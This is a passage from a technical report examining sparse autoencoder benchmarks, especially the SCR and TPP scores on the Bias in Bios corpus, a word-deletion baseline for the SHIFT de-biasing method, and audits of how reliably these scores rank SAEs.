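Unlike SCR, TPP does not divide by the possible change, so its scores are hard to compare across models. *SAEBench* found that SAEs for a Pythia-1B model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. The lower starting accuracy is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the higher scores, since it leaves the probes less accuracy to lose.

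### Three scores from one corpus

Bias in Bios supplies data for three of the eight measures in SAEBench:

- SCR takes four of its eight pairs from the biographies.
- TPP uses two datasets, and one of them consists of biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
- Sparse probing, which tests whether a probe can recognise a concept from one, two or five latents, uses the biographies as one of five datasets. Its tasks there are to tell one occupation from the others.

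Amazon reviews also appear in SCR, TPP and sparse probing. *SAEBench* reports that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of eight measures, but these three, which share data, are among the five. Architects and attorneys appear in both SCR and TPP. If the reversed version of SCR applies, the two scores may depend on the same latents, because both tests then ablate the latents for architects. A clean latent for architecture would raise an SAE's score both for removing a spurious correlation and for separating classes.

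However, SCR and TPP vary differently with sparsity. SCR is usually highest when 20 to 200 latents are active per token, while TPP keeps rising above 400 latents. In their release post, Karvonen and colleagues call this difference confusing because the two measures are so closely related. They suggest that very sparse SAEs may have to combine several concepts in one latent, but that would not explain why SCR is unaffected.

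### What wrong labels do to the scores

All three measures also inherit the corpus's label errors, whose effect on SCR depends on where they occur.

Suppose first that the probes are trained on correct labels and that a fraction $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random. A probe with true accuracy $A$ then agrees with the label in two cases: when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong. Its measured accuracy is

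$$A' = (1-e)A + e(1-A) = e + (1-2e)A.$$

All three accuracies in $S$ change in this way. The constant $e$ disappears in the subtractions, and the factor $(1-2e)$ cancels between numerator and denominator:

$$S' = \frac{(1-2e)(A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}})}{(1-2e)(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}})} = S.$$

With $e$ = 5%, the three accuracies for SHIFT on Pythia (61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%) would become 60.7%, 84.7% and 88.7%, and the score would still be 0.86. TPP has no denominator, so it is multiplied by $(1-2e)$ and falls from 0.19 to 0.17 in the example above.

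The cancellation fails if error rates differ between groups, and they probably do. The corpus has 65,049 male professors and 1,738 male nurses. If the program had mislabelled 0.15% of the male professors as nurses, about 100 of the people labelled male nurses would be professors, or nearly 6%. Mislabelling male nurses as professors at the same rate would add about three nurses to the male professors. If the errors are random, the rate can't be much higher than 0.15%, because the Gemma oracle of Marks and colleagues agreed with about 93% of the labels even in its worst group.

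Suppose that 10% of the labels in the conflicting groups are wrong and all the labels in the aligned groups are right. Measured changes in the conflicting groups would then shrink by a fifth, while those in the aligned groups would stay the same. SHIFT's score on Pythia would hardly change, because almost all of its gain is in the conflicting groups and the oracle's gain would shrink too. Its score on Gemma would fall from 0.30 to 0.21, because its 22-point loss on the aligned groups would not shrink.

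Errors that depend on the text have a different effect. The biased probe, the repaired probe and the oracle probably all misclassify a female professor of nursing whose biography reads like a nurse's, which scales the three accuracies equally and leaves $S$ unchanged. A male professor of nursing with a similar biography does lower the score, because the biased probe classifies him correctly from his gender and the repaired probe misclassifies him.

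Errors in the training data don't cancel either. Experimenters build the ambiguous set from the labels, so gender and profession look perfectly correlated in it even when some labels are wrong. If the program labelled a male nurse "professor", he would end up among the male professors. His label would match his gender but not the text, which would push the probe towards gender. A female professor with a wrong gender label would also end up there, but she would push the probe towards profession. Every correctly labelled example fits both signals, so a handful of errors could have a disproportionate influence, and might even change the direction in which SAEBench runs the test.

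Training errors can also inflate a method's score by weakening the oracle. If they had lowered the Pythia oracle's accuracy by two points and nothing else had changed, SHIFT's score would have risen from 0.86 to 0.91.

### SCR as evidence in later papers

Researchers who propose a new way to train SAEs now often report SCR. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which combines several SAEs into one, reports SCR scores for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B after ablating the "top 20 gender-related features" for the four pairs of professions. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR to test whether its latents are useful beyond reconstruction. Its method beat standard training at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it was slightly worse with fewer than about 110 active latents and better above that. Both papers describe the test as removing gender, even on Gemma, where the benchmark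 may have removed profession.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports gains on several measures, including SCR and TPP, and concludes that its features are "less prone to spurious correlations". SCR can't support that conclusion, because the spurious correlation is in the probe's training data, not in the text the SAE learns from. A high score means the SAE keeps two concepts in separate latents, so someone who knows which concept to remove can do so.

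SAEBench measures both $A_{\text{base}}$ and the best accuracy on the balanced set, where the biased probe does badly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) mistakenly explains the formula with an example in which $A_{\text{base}}$ is 95%, the accuracy on the biased data, and the best accuracy is 75%. With these numbers, an ablation that lowered accuracy to 75% would get a perfect score, and one that raised it to 98% would get −0.15. The mistake probably affects only the explanation, since the paper takes its scores from SAEBench.

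In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by Chanin, one of the researchers behind *SAEBench*, advised against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* still used SCR in August, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* used both scores in November.

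## Simple baselines: deleting gendered words

A result on Bias in Bios is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with concept bottleneck probing but did not try deleting "he" and "she" from the biographies. Tim Hua tried this and found that a probe trained on the remaining words did as well as SHIFT with retraining. He published the results in March 2025 as *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

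### Ablating only the embedding latents

Hua first examined where SHIFT's improvement on Pythia-70M came from. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated, 10 belong to the SAE on the embeddings and 45 to SAEs further into the model. He ablated the two sets separately and kept the original probe, as in SHIFT without retraining.

| Latents ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
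| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 other latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

The ten embedding latents alone gain 23.7 points, compared with 26.6 for all 55. The other 45 alone gain about 22. These two gains add up to far more than 26.6 points, so both sets must remove largely the same information. The embedding latents' 1.6-point lead in average accuracy could be chance, but a 14-point lead in the worst group is too large to be chance, even if the group has only about 430 people.

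Embedding latents are close to word detectors. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so an embedding latent can depend only on which token it is. The embedding SAE of Marks and colleagues uses about three latents per token and accounts for 96% of the variance.

The link to word deletion is easiest to see for a probe that reads the embeddings directly. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $n_t$ be the number of times it occurs in a biography of $T$ tokens. The probe's score is then

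$$s = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t n_t\,(w \cdot e_t).$$

Such a probe sums a fixed weight for each token, $w \cdot e_t$, and ignores word order. Deleting "she" from the text removes its term from the sum. Ablating latent $j$ keeps the term but reduces the weight of "she" by $h_j(w \cdot d_j)$. If "she" has a weight of 6 and a latent for female words provides 5.5 of it, ablation leaves a weight of 0.5, so it has almost the same effect as deletion.

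In the SHIFT experiment, the probe takes its input from a later layer, so the match is only approximate. But the later layers' only input is the edited embeddings, which is why ten early latents can have most of the effect of 45 later ones.

### Deleting the words themselves

Hua then deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a linear probe on the ambiguous set, without using SAEs. The table compares the results with those of Marks and colleagues. Hua did not name the second model or give worst-group figures for every probe.

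| Method | Model | Layer of the probe | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | Pythia-70M | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Word deletion | Pythia-70M | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Word deletion | Pythia-70M | 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Oracle | Pythia-70M | 4 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Word deletion | another model | embeddings | 92.7% | not given |
| Oracle | another model | embeddings | 89% | not given |

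At layer 1, deleting gendered words matches SHIFT with retraining on both measures and takes almost no compute. SHIFT on Pythia-70M used 16 SAEs, each of which Marks and colleagues trained on about two billion tokens.

At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues placed their probe, SHIFT with retraining is 6.6 points ahead. Hua does not explain why he chose layer 1. A developer with only the ambiguous set, which has no female professors or male nurses, could not have seen that layer 1 generalises better than layer 4, and might well have picked layer 4. So the baseline is as good as SHIFT only with a lucky or well-informed choice of layer. But an early layer is a reasonable choice for someone who believes that the task depends mostly on individual words, since they would not need the later layers.

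First names, which Hua left in the text, may explain why deletion works less well at layer 4. Many of the latents that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M respond to gendered names. At layer 1, the model may still represent "Alison" and "Nancy" as unrelated rare words, but by layer 4 it may represent both as female names, which would give the probe a single strong gender signal to learn from. Deleting first names as well would test this, but Hua did not try it.

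The probe on the embeddings of another model is the most telling result. Averaged embeddings carry no information about word order or context, so this probe is little more than a weighted word count, and it still classified 92.7% of the balanced set correctly. Nurses and professors differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier hardly needs a language model to tell them apart. (Hua adds that Pythia's own embeddings worked less well.)

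Oddly, this probe beat its oracle by almost four points. Hua attributes this to the random seed, but the amount of training data may also have contributed. The training part of the corpus has only about 1,100 male nurses, which limits a balanced training set to roughly 4,500 biographies, whereas an ambiguous set can have more than 22,000. An oracle trained on a fifth of the data does not set a strict upper limit on accuracy, so a method that matches it may still have room to improve.

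Gendered words also have to be deleted from the texts a classifier sees after training. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on texts without gendered words and then tested it on the full texts, it placed much more attention on "she" than a network that had seen the word in training. They attribute this to word embeddings, which give "she" a meaning even if the classifier never saw it in training. A probe that learned a little about gender from "husband" and "mother" could therefore respond strongly to "she" in unfiltered texts.

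### What the later layers add

Karvonen and colleagues had already compared SAE locations in an appendix to their 2024 paper, using biographies of professors and nurses and the model Pythia-70M. Most rows of their table use standard (ReLU) SAEs, and the last row uses a TopK SAE. Hua's experiment with the embedding latents replicates this comparison.

| Location of the ablated latents | Number of SAEs | Profession accuracy |
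|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0 | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0 to 4 | 16 | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 1 | 86% |
| Layers 0 to 4 | 15 | 84% |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 6 | 81% |
| Layers 3 and 4, activation vector only | 2 | 79% |
| Layer 4, activation vector only, TopK | 1 | 90% |

With standard SAEs, accuracy falls as the ablation moves further from the input words. Ablating with one SAE on the embeddings gives higher accuracy than ablating with 15 SAEs on the next five layers. The TopK SAE is an exception, since it sits at the layer the probe reads and gives higher accuracy than all 16 standard SAEs together.

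The SAE's location alone doesn't settle whether the 90% shows that it can do more than detect words. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the vector at the position of "she" still contains much of the original embedding after five layers. A latent at layer 4 that is active only on "she" and "her" would still be a word detector, and ablating it would help just as much.

Word deletion is a more informative comparison. Hua's probe at layer 4 reached 86.5% accuracy after the gendered words were deleted, 3.5 points less than the TopK SAE reached at the same layer without retraining. Removing the TopK latents may also have removed clues that Hua left in, such as first names. The evidence is weak, because the two experiments trained their probes differently, and Karvonen and colleagues trained many SAEs and may have reported one of the best. Average accuracy can also hide low accuracy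 on the worst group, as it did for Hua's 45 later latents.

A direct test would be to delete the gendered words, train a probe at layer 4, and then ablate the TopK SAE's gender latents. If accuracy rose well above 86.5%, these latents would have to represent more than the deleted words. Neither Hua nor Karvonen and colleagues ran this test.

In the Gemma-2-2B experiment of Marks and colleagues, the retrained probe reached 95.0% even without an SAE on the embeddings, but latents in the model's layers can detect words too. Hua tested only Pythia-70M and the unnamed second model, and he extends his criticism to Gemma because the texts are the same. That is reasonable, although his results don't show how well a Gemma probe would do on the shortened texts.

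### Why the gender signal is so narrow

Word deletion works so well here partly because De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography. The words that Hua deleted are nearly the same words that define the label. A program with a list of a dozen words could recover the gender label of almost every biography, but it would have no information once those words were deleted.

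Few unwanted signals can be listed and deleted the way gendered words can. A formatting cue that appears only with certain questions might be an exception, and deleting it would then be the right remedy. But no list of words separates good answers from answers that only look good to an overseer.

Deleting gendered words leaves other clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in their vocabulary against its correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible. The effect on the probe depends on whether the remaining clues are stronger or weaker than the evidence about profession.

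Suppose that a biography contains two independent signals, one for profession and one for gender, each with normally distributed noise. Let $d_p$ and $d_g$ be their strengths, defined so that a classifier using only the profession signal is right with probability $\Phi(d_p)$, and likewise for gender. The best linear classifier for the ambiguous set adds up the two signals, each weighted by its strength. Its accuracies on the aligned and conflicting groups are

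$$a = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d_p^2 + d_g^2}\right), \qquad c = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_p^2 - d_g^2}{\sqrt{d_p^2 + d_g^2}}\right).$$

If gender is the stronger signal, $c$ is below 50% and the classifier mostly follows gender. The Pythia oracle's 93% gives $d_p = 1.48$. Saillenfest and Lemberger used BERT to predict gender from the full texts with 99.4% accuracy, which gives $d_g = 2.51$. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from scrubbed texts with 68.2% accuracy, which gives $d_g = 0.47$.

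With these values, $c$ is about 8% before deletion and 90% after it. The original probe of Marks and colleagues scored 24.5% on the conflicting groups, and Hua's probe at layer 1 scored 89.2% in its worst group. The match is weak evidence, because the inputs come from different classifiers and De-Arteaga and colleagues also deleted first names. Still, the calculation shows why deletion need not be complete. Removing a dozen words leaves gender about a third as strong as profession, so the probe mostly follows profession.

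The model can also be used to work backwards from layer 4's average accuracy of 86.5%. It predicts that accuracy if gender could still be guessed correctly about 83% of the time, and first names could plausibly account for that.

### The gap that scrubbing left in 2019

Hua's result seems to contradict the original paper, in which deleting a similar list of words, along with first names, left much of the bias. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the occupations and in how the researchers measured bias.

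De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to choose among 28 occupations, some of which are hard to tell apart. In the experiment with swapped gender words, they also looked for people whose occupation a bag-of-words classifier predicted correctly only after the swap. Before the swap, it had misclassified 14.7% of these female rappers as models and 7.1% of these male paralegals as attorneys. The ten pairs of occupations with the highest shares include physician and surgeon, and architect and interior designer, but not professor and nurse.

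A small amount of gender information makes a larger difference when two occupations are similar. In the model above, the leftover signal of 0.47 produces a gap of about four points between the aligned and conflicting groups for professors and nurses. If the text identified the right occupation only 84% of the time ($d_p = 1$), the same signal would produce a gap of about 11 points. Hua's experiment would probably have looked less successful with physicians and surgeons.

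The studies also used similar measurements to answer different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether any gap remained between men and women, and found one. Hua tested whether deletion could match SHIFT, and found that it could. His probe's worst group was 4.5 points below its average, compared with 4.1 points for SHIFT with retraining. Neither method removed every trace of gender, so a gap remained with both, as in the 2019 study.

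Some of the gap in 2019 may come from men and women doing somewhat different work in the same occupation, rather than from a shortcut. Balancing the test set does not rule this out, but the effect is likely to be small with only two very different occupations.

### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks replied in the post's comments and agreed with the main criticism that a simple method with the same resources can match SHIFT on this task. He distinguished showing that a method works as intended from showing that it outperforms the alternatives.

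SHIFT still worked as intended, since the retrained probes did not relearn the shortcut, but Hua's results make this less surprising. If ablating the embedding latents is close to deleting the words, we should expect that a probe can't relearn the shortcut from them. The Gemma result is better evidence for SHIFT because there were no embedding latents to rely on.

The claim that SHIFT outperforms the alternatives does not hold on this corpus. Marks thinks people underrate how much this matters, and he explained why in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (end of March 2025). He argues that interpretability researchers should show that their methods can solve a practical problem, even a toy one, better than methods that involve no interpretability. The comparison has to be a "fair fight" with the best existing baseline, including any the researchers did not know about.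 He concedes that word deletion is such a baseline for SHIFT.

Word deletion is a fair comparison for SHIFT. Someone has to know that gender is the problem and write down the words, but the people who judged the latents for SHIFT also knew this, and neither method uses labelled exceptions. If the rules were looser and researchers could collect or generate new data that isolate gender, Marks is certain that SHIFT would lose.

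Marks also rejects the most natural defence of SHIFT, that word deletion will obviously fail on other tasks while nothing suggests that SHIFT will. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it should fail wherever deletion fails. He compares it with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. The maps looked convincing until researchers got equally convincing ones from an untrained network with random weights, and the technique turned out to be mostly detecting edges. Marks writes that he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

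Marks regards the results without embedding latents as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, which seems about right. On Pythia-70M, ablating the 45 later latents raised average accuracy by 22 points, so SHIFT does not depend entirely on the embedding SAE. But worst-group accuracy was still 58.5%, and some of those latents probably respond to single words. Hua did not report what happens when the probe is retrained after ablating only the later latents. That result would be useful because retraining closed most of the remaining gap in the original experiment. Marks concludes that only tests on other tasks can settle the question, and suggests Amazon reviews as a candidate.

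Researchers have kept using the task. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, find the latents that influence a classifier with sparse linear regression instead of slower estimates of indirect effects. They test the method on Bias in Bios with models of up to nine billion parameters and report accuracy comparable to earlier methods with much less computation. Any method that finds the pronoun latents should do well on this test, so the result is stronger evidence for the method's efficiency than for the quality of the latents it selects.

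Marks says SHIFT keeps one minor advantage over word deletion, because it can expose a correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas deletion requires someone to know what to delete. This is right in principle, since a person who reads through 67 latents and finds that most respond to "she", "he" and first names will realise that the classifier relies on gender. But the SHIFT experiment did not test this, because the annotators already knew about gender.

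Finding the gender signal in this corpus would not require SAEs either. A researcher could train a bag-of-words classifier on the ambiguous set and look at the words with the largest weights. Since "she" and "he" occur in most biographies and separate the two classes almost perfectly, they would very likely be near the top, and the researcher could delete them. This would be the same procedure as SHIFT, with words in place of latents. It would stop working if the unwanted signal were spread over many words or depended on their context, and SHIFT might have an advantage in those cases.

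## Audits of the benchmark score

Researchers use SCR to decide which of two SAEs is better, so the score needs to be repeatable and to rise with quality. Chanin based his advice against SCR and TPP on an audit of whether six of SAEBench's measures meet these requirements. He had helped create SAEBench, including its measure of feature absorption (a defect in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers). His audit leaves that measure out because it measures one defect, not an SAE's overall quality.

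Chanin scored the same SAE several times with different random seeds, tracked SAEs' scores during training, and compared the scores with the ground truth on synthetic data whose underlying concepts he knew.

### How much the score changes between runs

Chanin ran each measure with five seeds on the same SAE, one of Google's for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents. The seed determines random choices in the test, such as how probe training starts, so any difference between the runs is noise. With ten latents ablated, SCR averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, or 4.4% of the average.

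If two SAEs are equally good and each gets one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With an exactly known $s$, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 times that. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the wider *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier is 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s = 3.93 \times 0.008 \approx 0.031.$$

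The table gives some of the thresholds that the difference between two single-run scores must reach to count as evidence. A few were calculated for this report with the same formula.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
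| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

For TPP with 10 or 20 latents, the threshold is larger than the score itself, so a single run gives almost no information. For SCR, the threshold is only 0.031 on a score of 0.263. Karvonen and colleagues found a 30 to 40% lead for Matryoshka SAEs, and the low end of that lead is about 0.08 at this score, well above the threshold. Reseed noise therefore does not cast doubt on that result, but it matters for the small improvements that most new SAE designs offer.

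Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold for a reliable difference. Chanin puts it at roughly $1.6s$ for three seeds and $1.0s$ for five, but his formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. For SCR with ten latents, the smallest reliable difference with three seeds per SAE would be about 0.018, rather than the 0.013 implied by his stated figure.

The thresholds may be too strict for the way people use the benchmark. They are meant for comparing two SAEs with independent runs, but SAEBench trains its probes once and reuses them for every SAE in a comparison. Because both SAEs are scored with the same probes, some of the noise should cancel. Nobody seems to have measured how much.

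SCR scores are noisier on the biographies alone than on the full benchmark. In a smaller experiment on an SAE with 16,000 latents, Chanin calculated SCR from the four pairs of occupations in Bias in Bios, without the product reviews. The score was 0.208 with a standard deviation of 0.025 over three runs, compared with 0.287 and 0.009 for the full set of eight pairs. With only three runs, the multiplier on the standard deviation rises to about 6.1, so two single-run scores on the biographies would have to differ by about 0.15 to be distinguishable. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise, but one run of SCR is still weak evidence for a claim about gender and profession.

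### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the most active latents across a whole batch of tokens. One SAE of each type had 50 active latents per token and the other had 100. He ran SAEBench on 28 checkpoints of each.

With 500 latents ablated, SCR fell during training for all four SAEs. With ten ablated, it fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 and 0.05 over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin measured. Both drops are larger than the noise of a single run. TPP rose for all four SAEs with ten latents ablated and fell for all four with 50 or more. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated ratings of interpretability all improved steadily.

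Chanin's data don't support his claim that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He measured the slopes only after the first 100 million tokens, so the decline is from a partly trained SAE to a fully trained one. In a separate test, an SAE with random weights got an SCR of about zero.

A falling score may also be correct, since SAEs with better reconstruction do not always separate concepts better. If longer training splits gender into finer latents, ablating ten of them removes less of the gender information, and the score should fall. But someone who uses SCR to decide when to stop training, or to compare SAEs trained for different lengths, would then be measuring this splitting as much as any other property of the SAEs.

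The same four SAEs also provide some evidence in SCR's favour. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the random movement from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than this movement, and he regards 2 or more as comfortable. SCR's ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 with 2 to 20 latents ablated, about the same as for SAEBench's original version of sparse probing (2.8 to 4.2), but it dropped to 1.5 with 50 or more latents. The ratio for reconstruction error reached 14.2.

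These four SAEs differ a lot. People who develop SAEs usually compare close variants, so Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three training seeds for each variant. He then split the variation in each score into three parts:

| Share of the variation due to | SCR, 10 latents | SCR, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|
| The variant | 9% | 15% |
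| The training seed | 45% | 68% |
| Movement between checkpoints | 46% | 17% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 10% about one time in fifty, so the 15% is weak evidence of a real difference and the 9% is no evidence of one. With ten latents ablated, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner among the four variants. Chanin points out that random guessing gives three different winners 38% of the time, so this result is less bad than it sounds.

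With 20 latents, the SCR score changed little between checkpoints of one SAE but a lot between SAEs that differed only in their training seed. This suggests that SCR measures a real property of an individual SAE, such as whether it happened to learn clean latents for gendered words. The score could therefore help someone choose among finished SAEs, but it is a poor guide to which design is better unless the researcher trains several SAEs of each design.

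The four variants may also hardly differ in how well they separate concepts, in which case there was little difference for SCR to measure. Only reconstruction measures, two settings of sparse probing and one other score distinguished them reliably.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in Gemma, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial source of activation vectors that he had helped to create. Each vector is the sum of a constant and a few of 16,384 known directions. About two thirds of the directions form 128 trees, in which a direction can be active only if its parent is. He trained 35 SAEs of five types on these vectors, each with 4,096 latents, so none could have a separate latent for every direction.

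He rated an SAE's true quality by pairing its latents one to one with the true directions and averaging the cosine similarity within the pairs. A perfect SAE would score 1.

The synthetic version of SCR replaces profession and gender with two true directions from different trees, an intended signal $T$ and an unintended signal $S$. In the probe's training examples, either both signals are active or neither is.

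The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark score and true quality. A value of +1 means the score ranks the SAEs correctly, 0 means it is uninformative, and −1 means it reverses the order.

| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR is a fairly good guide to SAE quality with ten latents, but with 500, better SAEs tend to get lower scores. Its correlation with quality is already −0.31 with 50 latents, the number that Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results in 2024. TPP is uninformative with ten latents. It also correlated with quality (+0.42) when Chanin tested it on directions that the SAEs had no room to learn, so it probably measures something other than how well an SAE isolates the concepts it has learned.

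Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents are the true directions and have the correct activations. When ten latents were ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs got a higher SCR than the perfect one.

One likely reason is that SCR keeps the old probe. Suppose the probe's score is $2T + 3S - 2.5$, where $T$ and $S$ are each 1 if active and 0 if not, and the probe predicts that $T$ is present when the score is positive. The probe gets every training example right but relies more on $S$ than on $T$. The table shows its scores on the four kinds of test example when an ablation removes half or all of $S$.

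| Example | Before | Half of $S$ removed | All of $S$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ and $S$ | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 (wrong) |
| $T$ only | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| $S$ only | 0.5 (wrong) | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |

An SAE that removes only half of the unintended signal scores higher than one that removes all of it. Removing all of it leaves $T$ as the only difference between the examples, but the probe's constant of −2.5 is then too low, so it classifies every example as "no". Changing the constant to −1.5 would bring its accuracy to 100%. The probe that Marks and colleagues trained on Gemma seems to have had the same problem.

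Gender in the biographies is less one-sided than $S$. If an SAE has latents for both "he" and "she", ablating both moves the scores of men and women in opposite directions, and the probe's old constant may still fit. So the failure of the perfect SAE may exaggerate the problem for real text. Refitting the constant after each ablation would take little compute and would show how much of the failure comes from the old constant.

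The number of ablated latents probably contributes too. A perfect SAE has one latent for $S$, or two in the tasks where $S$ stands for either of two directions. Ablating ten latents therefore removes at least eight that represent something else, and ablating 500 removes an eighth of the dictionary. A worse SAE that spreads $S$ over many latents loses less from the ablation.

In his last synthetic test, Chanin checked whether these results depend on the artificial data. He made three variants of the data by changing how often the directions are active or how much their strength varies, and trained new SAEs on each. With ten latents ablated, SCR's correlation with quality was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. He considers these differences too large to be due to the random choice of tasks. But each correlation comes from only five SAEs. If the true correlation were +0.65 for every variant, a set of five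 would still give −0.10 or less roughly one time in ten. The differences are therefore much weaker evidence than the reversal between 10 and 500 latents, which Chanin found with all 35 SAEs.

The probe's settings also affect the result. On a set that included the perfect SAE and three broken ones, SCR's correlation with quality was +0.79 in one run with the standard batch size of 16, and +0.54 with a batch size of 64.

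### SAEs that ought to fail

A useful score should drop sharply when someone deliberately breaks the SAE, and SCR does. Chanin shuffled the decoder of one of Google's SAEs, so each latent was still active on the same words but had another latent's direction. Ablating the latent for "she" then subtracts an unrelated direction and leaves the gender information in the activations. He also made an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have as many active latents per token as the original, about 125.

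| SAE | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents | Sparse probing, 113 datasets | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.881 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.745 | 0.291 |

(RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact that a model has learned, such as which country Paris is in, without changing related facts.)

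Chanin found sparse probing on 113 datasets to be the most reliable measure, but it scores the shuffled SAE as highly as the original because it uses only the latents' activations, not their directions. The automated interpretability rating did not detect the shuffling either. Removing a signal with an SAE requires correct directions, so sparse probing can't replace SCR for that purpose. RAVEL can detect the fault, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B. The drop in TPP is less convincing than it looks in the table, since the original SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs.

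In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues got a different result with a random SAE, which did relatively well on TPP when no language model judged the latents. They attribute this to density. Before training, about 9,000 of its latents were active on each token, against about 125 in Chanin's random SAE. With so many random directions active, some will line up with any given probe by chance, and the procedure selects those. As their SAE became sparser during training, the scores with and without the judge began to agree. A random control should therefore be as sparse as the SAE under test.

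Both of these random SAEs are easy to beat because they are untrained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, propose harder controls, in which one part of the SAE stays random while the rest is trained as usual. They tested sparse probing but not SCR or TPP. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token.

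| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their controls match trained SAEs. The figures in their summary, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for RAVEL, come from two different controls, and no control comes close on every measure. In their significance tests, the trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The gaps are still surprisingly small given how much randomness the controls contain, and they leave little room to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones by sparse probing.

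The control that does best on RAVEL is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

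SCR depends on an SAE's directions in the same way as RAVEL, where fixing those directions at random cut the score from 0.72 to 0.55. An SAE with random directions would therefore probably score clearly lower on SCR than a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues have published a method for running such controls on new designs, and applying it to SCR would be a better test than either of Chanin's broken SAEs.

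### Why the earlier checks looked better

Karvonen and colleagues, who designed SCR, had also checked that it rises with training. In 2024, they trained SAEs on 200 million tokens and found that the score improved on average, reaching 85% of its final value after the first 20 million. For *SAEBench*, they tracked SAEs up to 500 million tokens and found that many measures reached most of their performance by 50 million and improved slowly after that.

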